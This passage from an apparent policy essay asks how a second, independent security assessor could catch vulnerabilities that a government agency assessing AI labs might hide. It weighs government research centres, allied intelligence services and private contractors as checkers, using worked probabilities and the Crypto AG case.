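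A second assessor could find flaws that the first one hid. In the earlier example, suppose an honest, equally skilled assessor independently tested the labs that had passed. It would pass about 90 of the 95 secure labs and only about 4 of the 37 insecure ones, raising confidence in a pass from 72 to 96 per cent. But if it could find none of the 27 flaws the first assessor had hidden, 28 insecure labs would pass both tests and confidence would rise only to 76 per cent. This is a realistic concern because an agency would probably hide the flaws that private testers were least likely to find.

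The second assessor would also need different loyalties. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that government-funded research centres check how the government evaluates models. It argues that these centres are independent of AI companies, which is an advantage, but they work closely with the agencies they would be checking, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres. Gekker and colleagues suggest rotating assessors and separating those who audit a lab from those who advise it. Rotation would help only if the next team came from outside the first team's agency.

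A foreign ally's agency would have different loyalties, but perhaps not different enough to make it a reliable second assessor. The Americans told GCHQ about Crypto AG, and several European services exploited the company's ciphers without warning its customers. Using an ally's agency would also give another intelligence service detailed knowledge of how to break into the lab. A private team under contract to the lab may be a better choice, even if it is less skilled, because it can use the lab's source code and AI models and has more to lose if the lab discovers that it withheld findings.
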